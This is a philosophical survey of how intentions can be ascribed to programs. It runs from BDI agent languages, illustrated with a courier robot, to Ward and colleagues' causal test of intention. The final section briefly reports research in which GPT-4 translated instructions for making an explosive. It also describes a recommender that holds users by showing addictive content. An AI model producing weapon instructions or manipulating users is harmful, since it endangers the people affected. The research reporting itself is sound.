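If ascribing an intention requires nothing inside the agent, intentions should be definable entirely from the outside. Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, set out to define them this way for an observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance. The observer records the agent's inputs (observations and messages) and its outputs (mainly actions and messages). Jonker and colleagues assume that two copies of an agent with the same history of inputs will be in the same internal state, which is reasonable for deterministic software. A description of the agent's past inputs can then replace a description of its internal state.

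Their definition of belief is short. An agent believes p if it has received the information that p and has not received the opposite information since:

Belief(p, t) ⇔ ∃t₀ ≤ t [Input(p, t₀) ∧ ∀t₁ ∈ [t₀, t] ¬Input(not p, t₁)].

By this definition, the courier robot stops believing that the lift works as soon as it receives the radio report of a fault, whether or not its software deletes anything.

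To define an intention, the observer chooses an action and an opportunity for it, and then looks for a statement γ about the agent's past inputs that meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* whenever γ is true and the agent believes that the opportunity exists, it performs the action then or later.
- *Necessity:* whenever the agent performs the action, γ was true then or earlier, at a time when the agent believed that the opportunity existed.

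Requiring an intention for every action rules out unintentional actions, so Jonker and colleagues suggest dropping that condition for agents that sometimes perform them. They define desires similarly, as states that lead to intentions when the agent believes it has an additional reason.

Their example is an animal that sometimes sees food and sometimes finds a screen in the way. In three of four recorded histories it eventually eats, but in the other it never eats, even though food is in plain view and there is no screen. The statement that fits all four is that the animal intends to eat when it sees food and has previously seen food disappear. The matching desire arises when food the animal saw before is absent, so "the agent desires what is no longer present". An observer can infer both the intention and the desire without knowing anything about the animal's brain.

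The definition of intention can be tried on the courier robot. Assume that it holds a parcel throughout and that an observer has recorded three histories, which cover everything the robot ever does:

| History | 9:00 | 9:01 | 9:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lift reported working | Order from room 12 | Robot calls the lift |
| B | Lift reported faulty | Order from room 12 | Robot climbs the stairs |
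| C | Lift reported working | No order | Robot stays in the lobby |

The action is calling the lift, and the opportunity is that the lift is working. The observer tries the statement "An order from room 12 is arriving". In history A, the statement is true at 9:01, the robot believes that the lift is working, and it calls the lift a minute later. In history B, the statement is also true at 9:01, but the robot does not believe that the lift is working, so the sufficiency condition does not require it to call the lift. In history C, the statement is never true and the robot never calls the lift. Both conditions hold, so the statement qualifies as the robot's intention to call the lift.

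The robot therefore intends to call the lift in history B as well, although it goes straight to the stairs and never activates Lift. But the observer could have chosen the statement "An order from room 12 is arriving, and the latest report is that the lift is working", which also meets both conditions and is false throughout history B. So even with a complete record of inputs and outputs, observers can ascribe the intention in history B or withhold it, depending on which statement they choose. Jonker and colleagues prove that any two of their belief statements about the same fact are always true at the same times. The example shows that this result does not extend to their intention statements. McCarthy feared much the same problem with rival sets of beliefs.

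Looking inside the program may not settle the matter. Jonker and colleagues allow for agents with internal intentions, and count an internal state as an intention if its presence meets the same two conditions. They say explicitly that they are not claiming any causal relationship. A log entry would therefore qualify if the program wrote it just before calling the lift and erased it just afterwards, even if no other part of the program ever read it.

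External definitions can still be useful. In an example from Jonker and colleagues, a manager notices that an employee tries to avoid urgent tasks that arrive without warning, and prevents this desire by mentioning in advance that such a task may come up. The manager's ascription does not have to match anything in particular inside the employee. The example supports the weak form of the objection, because a correct and useful report of an intention may not be evidence of an internal representation. It does not support the stronger form, because Jonker and colleagues leave open what the agent has inside.

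### True or false for the system itself

The objection needs a definite meaning for "content for the program", and Werner offers one way to supply it. He separates the language a designer uses to describe a group of agents from the language the agents use among themselves, and complains that programmers often mix the two. On his account, a message's meaning to an agent depends on how it changes that agent's state. If the message "room 12" sends one courier robot to the first floor and another to the twelfth, it means different things to them regardless of how the designer defines it in the manual, though neither robot can find out that it has misunderstood.

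Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher at Lehigh University, made this ability central to his theory in works from 1993 onwards. He holds in *Robots and Representations* that a state is a representation for a system only if it can be true or false for that system. Many states are true or false only for a user, designer or observer. If the lift breaks down and no report reaches the robot, an engineer can see that `working(lift)` is false, but nothing in the robot distinguishes this false belief from a true one.

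In *Is Cognition an Autonomous Subsystem?*, Bickhard mainly argues against *encodingism*, the view that an internal state represents whatever it corresponds to. Bickhard compares this view to Morse code, in which three dots can stand for the letter "s" because people who already know the letter have agreed on the code. One code can get its meaning from another, but the chain must end in symbols that don't get their meaning from any other code. An encodingist can say only that such a symbol "X" represents X, which gives it no content. An interpreter inside the system would not help, since its own representations would also need explaining. Bickhard cites Clancey to support the conclusion that internal representations cannot be the same kind of thing as external ones.

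Bickhard also rejects the suggestion that an internal pattern represents whatever has the same structure. Sameness of structure holds in both directions, but a table does not represent anyone's thought of it. A pattern also shares its structure with far too many things. The robot's belief about the lift corresponds to the lift, but also to the radio signal and to the state of the control unit that sent it. His main objection is that these theories cannot explain error, because a representation exists only if the correspondence does, and the correspondence makes it correct.

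A defender of correspondence could answer that a state may have the function of corresponding to something and fail to perform it. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast, for example, has wrongly signalled a fire. Bickhard knows of such theories but doubts that any succeeds. He also asks for something stronger, *system-detectable error*, which is a mistake that the system itself can register. The smoke alarm can't register that there is no fire, although the people in the kitchen know it, so it goes on ringing. Bickhard argues that no system could learn from its mistakes unless it could detect them.

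His own account starts from the fact that a robot's outputs affect its surroundings and so its later inputs. It works as follows:

1. The system has a subroutine that can interact with the environment.
2. It stores a pointer to this subroutine, together with pointers to the internal states in which the interaction may end. One of these might point to a memory location that will then contain a 1.
3. It runs the subroutine. The state in which it ends up depends partly on how the environment responds.
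4. If it ends up in none of the indicated states, its indication was false, and the system can detect this by checking its own memory.

Bickhard calls such an indication an anticipation. It implicitly attributes to the environment whatever properties would lead to one of the indicated states. The outcomes have to be internal, because a system that already represented external outcomes would be using the ability the theory is supposed to explain. A pointer is just computing machinery, so he can use pointers without presupposing representation.

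Anticipations help a system choose what to do, as when a frog sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk and must either flick its tongue or jump into the water. They also make learning possible. As Bickhard puts it, "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned."

Bickhard thinks more complicated representations are built from linked anticipations. A small child can look at a toy block, turn it over, chew it or throw it, and each of these possibilities indicates that the others are available, perhaps after some intermediate step. The pattern survives when someone puts the block in a toy box, but not when someone burns it. He proposes that for the infant, the block is this stable pattern of possible interactions. The child learns what it is made of much later. He presents this as an outline, to show that his theory could extend beyond the simplest cases.

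### Bickhard's criterion and the courier robot

The courier robot's program has something close to an anticipation. Its plan Lift continues only if the subroutine `ride_lift(room12)` succeeds, and a failure triggers Retry. The result of the ride depends on the world outside the program, and the program registers that result without an engineer's help. If this is an anticipation, the robot has a primitive representation by Bickhard's standard, and the strong conclusion that it represents nothing is false.

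It is not quite clear that the failed lift ride counts as a mistake. Every conditional instruction in a program has two branches, and a programmer would not normally call one of them a mistake. For Bickhard, the difference is that the system has indicated an outcome beforehand and can use it to choose actions or to learn. The robot does not choose the lift because of an indicated outcome, since its interpreter takes the first applicable plan. It does not learn from the failure either. If no fault report arrives, it registers each failed ride but keeps the belief that caused it, that the lift works, and calls the lift again. A dMARS agent comes somewhat closer, because it records which copy of a plan has failed and does not retry that copy.

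Even on the generous reading, the robot anticipates very little. It can be wrong, by its own standard, about whether `ride_lift(room12)` will succeed, but not about whether the parcel will reach room 12. If a faulty map leads the robot to room 21 and `drive_to(room12)` still reports success, the robot gives the parcel to the wrong person, removes the finished plans from its stack and waits for the next order. The customer in room 12 can detect this error. To detect it, the program would need a description of the intended result and a way of checking it, which some later BDI languages provide.

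McDermott's test should also be applied to Bickhard's terms. Without the words "anticipation" and "error", his account describes a program that runs subroutine S2, looks for a 1 in location L4, and passes control to R9 if it finds a 0. A washing machine does something similar when it starts its pump, waits for the water level to fall, and stops with a fault code if it does not. Bickhard might welcome this result, as he ascribes primitive representations to simple artificial agents as well as simple organisms. His criterion excludes Shoham's light switch, which receives no input from the current it transmits. But it admits many appliances to which nobody would ascribe an intention, so system-detectable error is at most one requirement for intending.

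### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the robot can first point out that the copy of Lift on the intention stack is a separate item that affects what the robot does, unlike the chess program's love of its queen. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "intending" can only describe a pattern in the robot's movements. But it doesn't answer the argument set out at the start, which is that activated plans exist and cause behaviour but don't get content from doing so. A coin stuck in the lift door could also cause the robot to take the stairs, and the coin has no content.

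The stack is a better example than the coin because its details affect what the robot does. If the engineer replaces room12 with room21 in the copy of the plan, the robot goes to a different door. But a key with different teeth also opens a different door, and the key itself does not represent a door. The reply therefore shows only that the program contains a structured cause of its behaviour, which is not enough to answer the objection.

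Another reply is that the robot's record still plays the same role after it is renamed. According to *functionalism*, a widely held view in the philosophy of mind, a mental state is whatever plays the right role among inputs, outputs and other states. On this view, the record could be an intention under any name, provided that it does enough of what intentions do in people. McDermott's test would then support the claim that the robot has intentions, because it shows that the role depends mostly on the program rather than on how a reader interprets the names.

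But the role inside the program does not determine what the record is about. The renamed listing could also run a telephone exchange. When a caller with credit requests a call to number X, the exchange tries to connect it by cable if the cable is working and by satellite otherwise, and then charges the caller. Each line of the listing corresponds to a part of this procedure. If the same internal role fits both a delivery and a telephone call, it cannot by itself make `g7(x3)` about room 12.

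A functionalist can include the sensors and motors in the program's role, which clearly distinguishes a courier robot from a telephone exchange. This is a better answer, and close to what Agre and Chapman wanted when they asked for a causal account of how a program connects with things in the world. It still doesn't settle Bickhard's question, because an engineer may be able to trace the robot's connection to room 12 even if the robot cannot check it. The reply is therefore strongest for programs whose role includes noticing and correcting mistakes about the room.

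A different reply, based on Dennett's position, is that there is no further fact to find. If the intentional stance reliably predicts what the robot will do, then the robot is as much a believer as anything is, and those who demand content "for the program" are asking for something that not even people have in addition to their dispositions. Someone who accepts this will reject the premise that intending requires a special kind of content.

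Dennett's view would support the statement that the robot intends to deliver the parcel, but not the inference from the plan's activation to that intention. On his view, the evidence for an intention is the pattern in an agent's behaviour. A robot modelled on Pengi, with no stack, would have the same intention if it behaved in the same way. A plan copied onto a stack might help to explain why the pattern exists, but it would be neither necessary nor sufficient for ascribing the intention.

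The objection may also prove too much, because anyone who infers from the robot's borrowed labels that it has no intentions should infer the same about people. Neuroscientists label brain cells by their role in a scientific theory, just as programmers label plans by their role in a design. If a researcher labels a group of cells "intention to reach left" because they are active before such movements, the label does not show that their activity has content for the person.

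This is a serious problem for the strong conclusion but not for the weak one, since a label on a group of cells is no evidence of an intention. Researchers have other evidence of people's intentions, because people can say what they mean to do, notice when they have walked to the wrong room and turn back. The strong conclusion needs a difference between brains and programs. Baker proposed the first-person perspective and Searle proposed understanding, but both are hard to test for. Bickhard's proposal, anticipation, is easier to test for, but it does not separate brains from programs, because he expects to find it in frogs, infants and suitably designed robots. On his theory, whether an error about room 12 can be an error for the courier robot itself, and not just for an observer, depends on how engineers build the robot.

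## Goals that the program itself can check, 2002 to 2011

The courier robot's AgentSpeak program contains no description of a successful delivery that it could check. Suppose the lift is out of order and, while the robot waits for it, the customer from room 12 walks through the lobby, takes the parcel from the robot's tray and taps her staff card on its reader. The sensing software deletes the belief `holding(parcel)` and adds `delivered(room12)`. When the lift's fault report then arrives, Retry posts `!reach(room12)` again, and the robot climbs the stairs with an empty tray even though the customer already has the parcel.

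Neither change of belief triggers a plan. The Deliver plan requires `holding(parcel)`, but the interpreter checks this only when selecting it.

### Goals that work like procedure calls

In AgentSpeak(L), the goal `!reach(room12)` ends when the chosen plan finishes, just as a procedure call ends when its code has run. Khan (2007) writes in a survey of the field, *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, that such goals "serve the same purpose as procedure calls". These *procedural goals* trigger a plan but don't describe an end state. A *declarative goal*, such as `delivered(room12)`, describes an end state that the program can look for among its beliefs.

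In the logics of intention, goals had always been declarative, meaning that they described states to be reached. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002) called these "goals-to-be" and distinguished them from "goals-to-do", which are actions to perform. They thought nobody had managed to connect the logics with the programs mainly because programming languages lacked goals-to-be.

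*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) uses the example of a hungry cat to show that completing a plan is different from achieving its goal. The cat knows that there is food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. If someone moves the chair, the plan fails, but the cat can still reach the food by way of a shelf. If it finds food on the shelf, it achieves its goal before finishing the new plan. If someone moves the food instead of the chair, the cat completes its original plan but finds no food on the table.

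A program with only procedural goals handles these cases badly unless the programmer has foreseen them. Khan describes a cat programmed in 3APL, another agent language of the period, that finds food on the chair and jumps to the table anyway. To make the cat abandon its plan when it finds food, the programmer would need a separate rule for each part of the plan that could remain, because the cat might find food at any stage. Even a plan of three actions would need three such rules.

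### A goal with a success condition and a failure condition

Winikoff and colleagues combined the two kinds of goal in a small language called CAN, the Conceptual Agent Notation. Its central construct is

Goal(s, P, f),

which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". The conditions s and f are formulas about the agent's beliefs, and they must exclude each other. For the courier robot, s could be `delivered(room12)` and f could be `cancelled(room12)`. CAN handles the goal as follows:

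1. If the agent already believes s or f, the goal ends at once, as a success or a failure respectively.
2. Otherwise the agent starts a plan from P, and the interpreter watches for s and f while the plan runs.
3. If the agent comes to believe either of them, the interpreter abandons the rest of the plan and ends the goal.
4. If the plan ends while the agent believes neither, the agent keeps the goal and tries again.

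If S₀, S₁, S₂, … are the states an agent passes through while pursuing a goal, the sequence ends at the first state in which s or f is true. If there is no such state, the sequence never ends.

The failure condition f determines how committed the agent is. If f can never be true, the agent is blindly committed in Rao and Georgeff's sense, because it drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. If f is a condition under which success is impossible, the agent is roughly single-minded. The condition `cancelled(room12)` lets the robot give up a delivery it could still make. Winikoff and colleagues conceded that programmers could already get this behaviour with the maintenance conditions in dMARS plans. But they thought goals were important enough to represent directly, partly because a program could then reason about them.

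CAN was less suited to a changing world than the cat example suggests. Its formal rules assume that actions always succeed, and they allow only the agent's own plans to change its beliefs. The published cat program therefore represents the human moving the chair as a step in the cat's own plan for jumping onto it.

### Giving up the soda to quench the thirst

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), found another weakness in CAN, which concerns subgoals. In their example, an agent who wants to quench her thirst goes to a shop to buy a can of soda, but it has sold out and has only bottles of water. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole goal of quenching her thirst because her current plan cannot continue. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery, since she has not bought any and buying it is not impossible. A sensible agent would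 give up the soda and buy water.

Their language, CANPLAN2, which they developed further in 2011, produces this behaviour by restricting step 4. When a plan for a goal gets stuck or ends without success, the interpreter restarts the goal only if the agent can do something towards it. Otherwise the goal is blocked, and the interpreter can look for another plan for the higher goal it served. The interpreter works from the bottom up, so if the agent also had a plan for getting soda from a vending machine, she would try the machine before settling for water.

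Sardina and Padgham also changed the agent's cycle so that the agent runs one step of an intention, takes in all new information from its sensors, and then drops every declarative goal it believes achieved or impossible. They proved that if an agent starts with no such goals, it will have none at the end of any later cycle. CAN gave no such guarantee, so an agent could go on pursuing a goal it had already achieved. Sardina and Padgham did not see how to define a similar property for procedural goals, because the program does not record what they are for.

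### Declarative goals throughout, and by hand

de Boer and colleagues went further in their language GOAL, in which all goals are declarative. A GOAL agent has a store of beliefs and a store of goals, and its rules select one action at a time by consulting both. One rule for the courier robot might be to call the lift if it has the goal `delivered(room12)` and believes that it is in the lobby and that the lift is working. Once it believes that it has delivered the parcel, the goal disappears and the rule no longer applies. There is no half-finished plan to abandon, because this version of GOAL has no plans of several steps. Winikoff and colleagues considered this too weak, since a programmer could not simply write down a sequence of actions that is known to work.

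AgentSpeak programmers could also add the checks themselves. Hübner and colleagues showed in 2006 that certain patterns of ordinary AgentSpeak plans can serve as declarative goals of various types. For the courier robot, one plan could do nothing if the robot already believes `delivered(R)`, and another could make the delivery and end by testing for that belief. To abandon the journey halfway, the robot would need a third plan, triggered when it gains that belief.

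Some tasks have no end state to describe. A robot told to patrol a corridor, for example, can check only whether it has done so. Khan reports that the designers of Jadex, another BDI platform, distinguished achievement goals from "perform goals", which succeed once the agent has carried out an activity. By 2008 there were so many varieties of goal that *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) proposed a framework to unify them.

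### The courier robot with a declarative goal

In CANPLAN2, a rule can create a goal whenever the agent holds certain beliefs and is not already pursuing that goal. The courier robot could have the rule

order(R) ∧ ¬delivered(R) ∧ ¬cancelled(R) ⇝ Goal(delivered(R), !deliver(R), cancelled(R)).

The plan for `!deliver(R)` has the same condition and body as the old plan Deliver, so it requires the robot to be holding the parcel. Lift and Stairs are unchanged. Retry is no longer needed, because the interpreter itself tries the remaining plans when one fails.

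When the customer takes the parcel in the lobby and taps her card, the robot adds `delivered(room12)` to its beliefs. At the end of the same cycle, the interpreter drops the goal and the plans for achieving it, and the robot stays where it is. The table compares the old and new programs in this case and five others.

| What happens | With a procedural goal | With a declarative goal |
|---|---|---|
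| The customer takes the parcel in the lobby and taps her card | The robot climbs the stairs with an empty tray | It drops the goal and stays in the lobby |
| The customer cancels the order by radio message | It delivers the parcel | It drops the goal and keeps the parcel |
| A faulty map leads it to room 21, where someone takes the parcel without tapping a card | It removes the finished plans and waits for the next order | It keeps the goal and looks for another plan |
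| The lift reports a fault | It takes the stairs | It takes the stairs |
| A message to charge until noon arrives on the way | It may turn back and forth between the two tasks | It may do the same |
| The customer taps her card by mistake while the parcel is still on the tray | It delivers the parcel | It drops the goal and keeps the parcel |

At room 21 the robot finishes its plan without coming to believe `delivered(room12)`. Its only plan for delivering requires a parcel, which it no longer has, so the goal is blocked. If the programmer had supplied another plan for this situation, such as asking the office to trace the parcel, the robot would now use it. With the procedural goal, nothing left in the program would trigger that plan.

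The clash with charging remains because CANPLAN2 adopts goals without checking whether they conflict, a limitation that Sardina and Padgham acknowledged. Declarative goals make such a check possible. Winikoff and colleagues outlined how a program could compare the conditions of two goals and add up the resources they need. An agent with 50 units of energy could combine a goal that needs 20 with either of two subgoals that need 25 each, but it could not achieve all three. Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language*, later complained that languages with declarative goals still ignored an agent's other intentions when selecting plans. In this respect those languages remained further from Bratman's theory than IRMA, whose compatibility filter took existing intentions into account.

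### Whether a missed goal is an error for the program

At room 21, the mistake is the assumption that the plan would achieve the goal. The unachieved goal is not itself a mistake, because a goal is supposed to describe something that is not yet true. Sardina and Padgham state the assumption openly, since their rule for restarting goals relies on there being good reason to believe that a plan will succeed whenever its condition is true. When the plan ends and the robot does not believe `delivered(room12)`, the interpreter detects without an engineer's help that the expected result is missing, so it keeps the goal. This is a system-detectable error in Bickhard's sense, and it concerns the outcome of the whole delivery, whereas the old program could detect only that a single action had failed.

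But the program makes limited use of the error. Bickhard connected detecting error with learning, but when CANPLAN2 restarts a goal, it restores all the original plans, including the one that has just not achieved it. If someone put the parcel back on the tray, the robot would follow the same faulty map to room 21. Sardina and Padgham recognised that an agent may pursue a goal for too long if it always has a plan it can carry out but that never works.

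A sceptic can also object that the program merely compares two stored symbols. It checks whether its list of beliefs contains a term that matches `delivered(room12)` in the goal, and the programmer gave both terms their meaning. If the software for the card reader wrote `delivered(r12)` by mistake, the terms would never match, and the program would register a failure after every successful delivery.

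This shows that the check does not depend on the meaning the programmer had in mind. The error may still be real, since Bickhard himself required a system to compare internal states. On his theory, how the second symbol gets into the program matters more. The programmer could have ended the plan with an instruction to add the belief `delivered(R)`, much as Alechina and Logan's vacuum cleaner adds the belief that a room is clean. Every time the robot finished the plan, even at room 21, it would then believe that it had succeeded, so it could never register this error. The cat in Winikoff and colleagues' program similarly updates its location by recording the place it meant to jump to. With the card reader, the belief depends on what someone in the building does, so the check can succeed or fail.

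The card tapped by mistake is a harder case for defenders of the robot. The robot now believes both that it is holding the parcel and that it has delivered the parcel, and nothing in the program compares these beliefs. It drops the goal, whereas the older, simpler program would have delivered the parcel. The formal results do not cover this failure. When Winikoff and colleagues relate CAN's behaviour to states of the world, they assume that the agent's beliefs agree with the world on every condition. Sardina and Padgham write that their agent will never desire goals that are "currently true", but their proof covers only goals that the agent believes are true.

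A programmer could require the tray to be empty before the delivery counts as a success, and the robot would then ignore the accidental tap. A faulty weight sensor could still mislead it. Human couriers also make errors they do not detect, such as accepting a forged signature, so a few such errors do not show that the robot's beliefs have no content. But a courier who notices the parcel still in her bag will normally realise something is wrong without a rule for that case. The robot needs either a condition the programmer has thought of or a correction from outside. If the office deleted the false belief, for example, the rule for creating goals would start the delivery again.

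Declarative goals don't answer the weaker form of the objection, because the interpreter activates Lift in the same way whether or not the program can check the delivery. But they count against the stronger claim that nothing in the program is true or false for the program itself. By Bickhard's standard, the robot with the card reader can be wrong in its own terms about whether its plan will lead to someone tapping a card from room 12. The programmer meant `delivered(room12)` to be about the parcel reaching the customer, and if the card is tapped but the parcel hasn't reached the customer, the robot can't discover the error.

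## Tests of intention by function and by cause, 2022 to 2024

McDermott's renaming test removes the help a program gets from the word "intention", but it doesn't show what would justify using the word. Two later proposals try to show this. Will Bridewell, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, listed what people expect an intention to do, so that engineers can check a program for each item. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues asked which outcomes an agent acts to bring about. Their test is to make an outcome certain and check whether the agent still has a reason to act as it did.

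### Nine things people expect of an intention

We predict what other people will do from their beliefs, goals and intentions, and we treat talking assistants such as Siri and Alexa the same way. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) argued that users get frustrated with such programs partly because the programs can't do what these predictions lead users to expect. He did not think BDI agents had solved this problem. He wrote that the terms used to describe them have a meaning related to the everyday one but "not nearly as rich". For example, if we know someone's plan, we can predict which objects and events will matter to her, but a BDI program may contain nothing that supports such a prediction.

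He listed nine functions and properties of intentions. Three concern planning and come largely from Bratman. An intention stores the results of deliberation, commits a person to a future action, and lets her coordinate with her future self. Someone who intends to walk to the bakery can plan to stop at the shop next door and to have a sandwich tomorrow, but she can't plan to buy more than she can carry.

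Three more conditions concern action. People expect anyone who does something intentionally to have the skill to do it reliably. If a beginner hits the bullseye with her first dart and misses with the next two, people may call the hit luck. They also expect anyone acting intentionally to be able to report what they are doing. Bridewell imagines Amelia, who wants to give away her old coat but can't find it, because her mother has already put it in the box that Amelia is taking to the donation centre. Amelia intends to donate the coat but does not know that she is doing so. Finally, the report should be clear and true, and whether it is depends on how it describes the action. Someone who knocks over a cup while reaching for a book intentionally reached for the book but did not intend to knock over the cup.

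The remaining three concern control. Intentions work at several levels, from the general aim of getting a pen, to the choice of a particular pen, to the movement of the hand. They guide and monitor what a person does, so a driver who finds the road blocked looks for another route. They can also have triggering conditions, as when a dieter decides in the morning to refuse dessert once the menu comes.

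Bridewell applied the list to AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Se-dol. AlphaGo appeared to have the three properties of action: it has the skill, its move is also its report, and it acts only under the description of making suitable moves in Go. He found no obvious counterpart to the planning and control items. In his analysis, which he called brief and informal, AlphaGo chooses each move in isolation, doesn't commit itself to any later move and has no triggering conditions.

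The courier robot does better on planning and control. The table applies the list to the version of the robot with procedural goals, which runs the plans Deliver, Lift, Stairs and Retry in Jason.

| Function or property | Courier robot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the results of deliberation | Only if added | It stores its choice of plan, but it takes the first applicable one unless the programmer writes a way of weighing them |
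| Commits to future action | Has it | Handing over the parcel waits on the stack while the robot travels |
| Coordinates with its future self | Lacks it | It starts charging until noon without comparing this with the delivery |
| Has the skill | Has it | It usually reaches the right room, if its map is good |
| Can report its current intention | Only if added | The stack holds the information, but no plan sends it to anyone |
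| Reports clearly and truly | Only if added | A report would have to leave out the failed copy of Lift |
| Represents the action at several levels | Has it | Deliver sets the task, Lift gives the route and the motor code steers to a door |
| Guides and monitors | Only if added | Jason registers a failed action, but the programmer had to write Retry, and a check on the delivery needs a declarative goal |
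| Has triggering conditions | Has it | Every plan has a trigger |

The last entry makes the robot seem more capable than it is, because nothing in its four plans lets it make a rule for itself. The dieter made her own rule, and a human courier can decide at breakfast to hand over the parcel in the lobby if she meets the customer there.

Bridewell did not say how many entries a system must satisfy to have intentions, so no number of them would settle whether the robot intends anything. He called the list incomplete and expected that any one system would need only part of it. He asked researchers who claim that a system has intentions to name the functions it performs, connect them with its task and explain why they are enough. Most of the entries would still apply after McDermott's renaming, since an engineer could find the waiting step of Deliver just as easily under the name `m1(a)`. Reports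 are the exception, because the customer would learn nothing from a message that the robot is busy with `g7(x3)`.

### Treating every successful model as insufficient

Bridewell did not want researchers to stop once a program had all nine. He recommended a method from research on consciousness, which Bridewell and Isaac (2021), in *Apophatic science*, had named after the theological tradition of describing God only by what God is not. For intention, it works as follows:

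1. List the functions that an intention seems to perform.
2. Build a program that performs them, and verify that it does.
3. Reject the program as insufficient for intention.
4. Ask what is missing, add it to the list and start again.

Suppose an engineer gives the courier robot a compatibility filter, so that it rejects the order to charge until noon. Under this method, she concludes that intention requires more than coordinating plans, and looks for what else it involves. One candidate is attention. Bridewell describes a driver so occupied with changing the radio station that she misses both the sign for her exit and the spoken directions. Her intention has changed what she notices, whereas the robot's sensors give the same readings whatever plan it is carrying out.

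Bridewell and Isaac's own example is the mirror test, which an animal passes if it investigates a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror. Some researchers had taken passing the test as a sign of self-consciousness. After programmers built an artificial agent that passed by mechanically proving theorems, the test no longer seemed to have much to do with self-consciousness.

An obvious objection is that no system could ever pass, even if it had intentions. Colleagues of Bridewell and Isaac raised the same worry about consciousness. The two replied that their rule is a stipulation about method, not a factual test, so rejecting a model does not show that it lacks consciousness. They also described two signs that the research has gone as far as it can. If experimenters find no further phenomena to add, they should reconsider the rule and perhaps abandon it. If modellers find a phenomenon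 they cannot reproduce, that could be a reason to give up the view that computation is enough for consciousness.

The reply protects the method, but step 3 then gives no evidence about any particular robot, since the verdict would be the same whether or not the robot intended anything. The rule is also harder to justify for intention than for consciousness. Bridewell and Isaac adopted it because consciousness is subjective and scientific data are public, so no data could confirm that a model is conscious. But anyone can observe a robot keeping to a decision or finding another route, or look for these abilities in its program. A functionalist could therefore welcome the growing list and still reject step 3, arguing that a program that did everything on a complete list would have intentions.

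### The outcomes an agent acts for

Systems that learn from data usually have no plan library to inspect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, wanted a definition of intention that would cover such systems, and objected that BDI frameworks usually take intention as a primitive notion. They defined the intention *with which* an agent acts, which Davidson had also studied, and set aside the intentions for the future that Bratman had studied.

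Their basic idea is to compare the agent's action with an alternative. The agent intended an outcome if the alternative would be just as good for the agent were it certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. But the dentist's patient would still want her filling if she were going to feel the pain anyway, so she does not intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff's logic allowed her to intend the filling without intending the pain, but this test explains why she does not intend the pain.

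The full definition uses a *structural causal influence model*, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision, and others depend on chance or on earlier variables. At least one variable is a *utility*, a number that measures how well things go for the agent. A *policy* is the agent's rule for deciding based on what it observes, and a *setting* is one possible outcome of all the chance factors.

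Let π be the agent's policy and EU(π) its expected utility. Pick some outcomes and some settings, and let EU\*(π′) be the expected utility of an alternative policy π′ if, in those settings, those outcomes were certain to be as they are under π. The agent intends the outcomes in those settings if, for some available π′,

EU(π) ≤ EU\*(π′),

and no smaller selection of outcomes or settings would satisfy this. The requirement of a smallest selection excludes side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because the money alone would make leaving the garage standing just as good.

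The main example in the paper is a recommendation algorithm. A user prefers either comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5. The algorithm can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches if the content is addictive or matches his preference. The algorithm's utility is 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't. Suppose it always shows addictive content, and compare this with always showing comedy:

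| Policy | Utility if he prefers comedy | Utility if he prefers drama | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, if he is certain to watch when he prefers drama | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The guarantee makes comedy as good as addictive content, so the algorithm intends the user to watch when he prefers drama. By the same calculation with drama as the alternative, the algorithm also intends him to watch when he prefers comedy.

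What the algorithm intends by showing addictive content depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. The algorithm could also match each user's preference, a policy with an expected utility of 1 even when no outcome is guaranteed. If this were the only alternative, the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes would be empty, and the algorithm would intend nothing by showing addictive content.

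### Results from a video game and from language models

Researchers cannot directly read a utility or a model of the world off a neural network, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version of the definition. In this version, an observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They proved that the behavioural version agrees with the original for an agent that maximises expected utility under every such change to its environment and switches policies only to gain utility.

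They applied the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was directly in front of this agent, it still travelled to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. An observer who watched only the original levels could easily have missed this difference.

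They also tried the test in conversations with GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call an emergency number. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to make him seek medical help. In another test, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting if he had already said it, but kept hinting if he said "apple".

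In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition awkwardly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it put harmlessness before helpfulness. The test requires a change that makes one outcome certain without altering the agent's goals or understanding, but an extra sentence in a prompt may alter those too.

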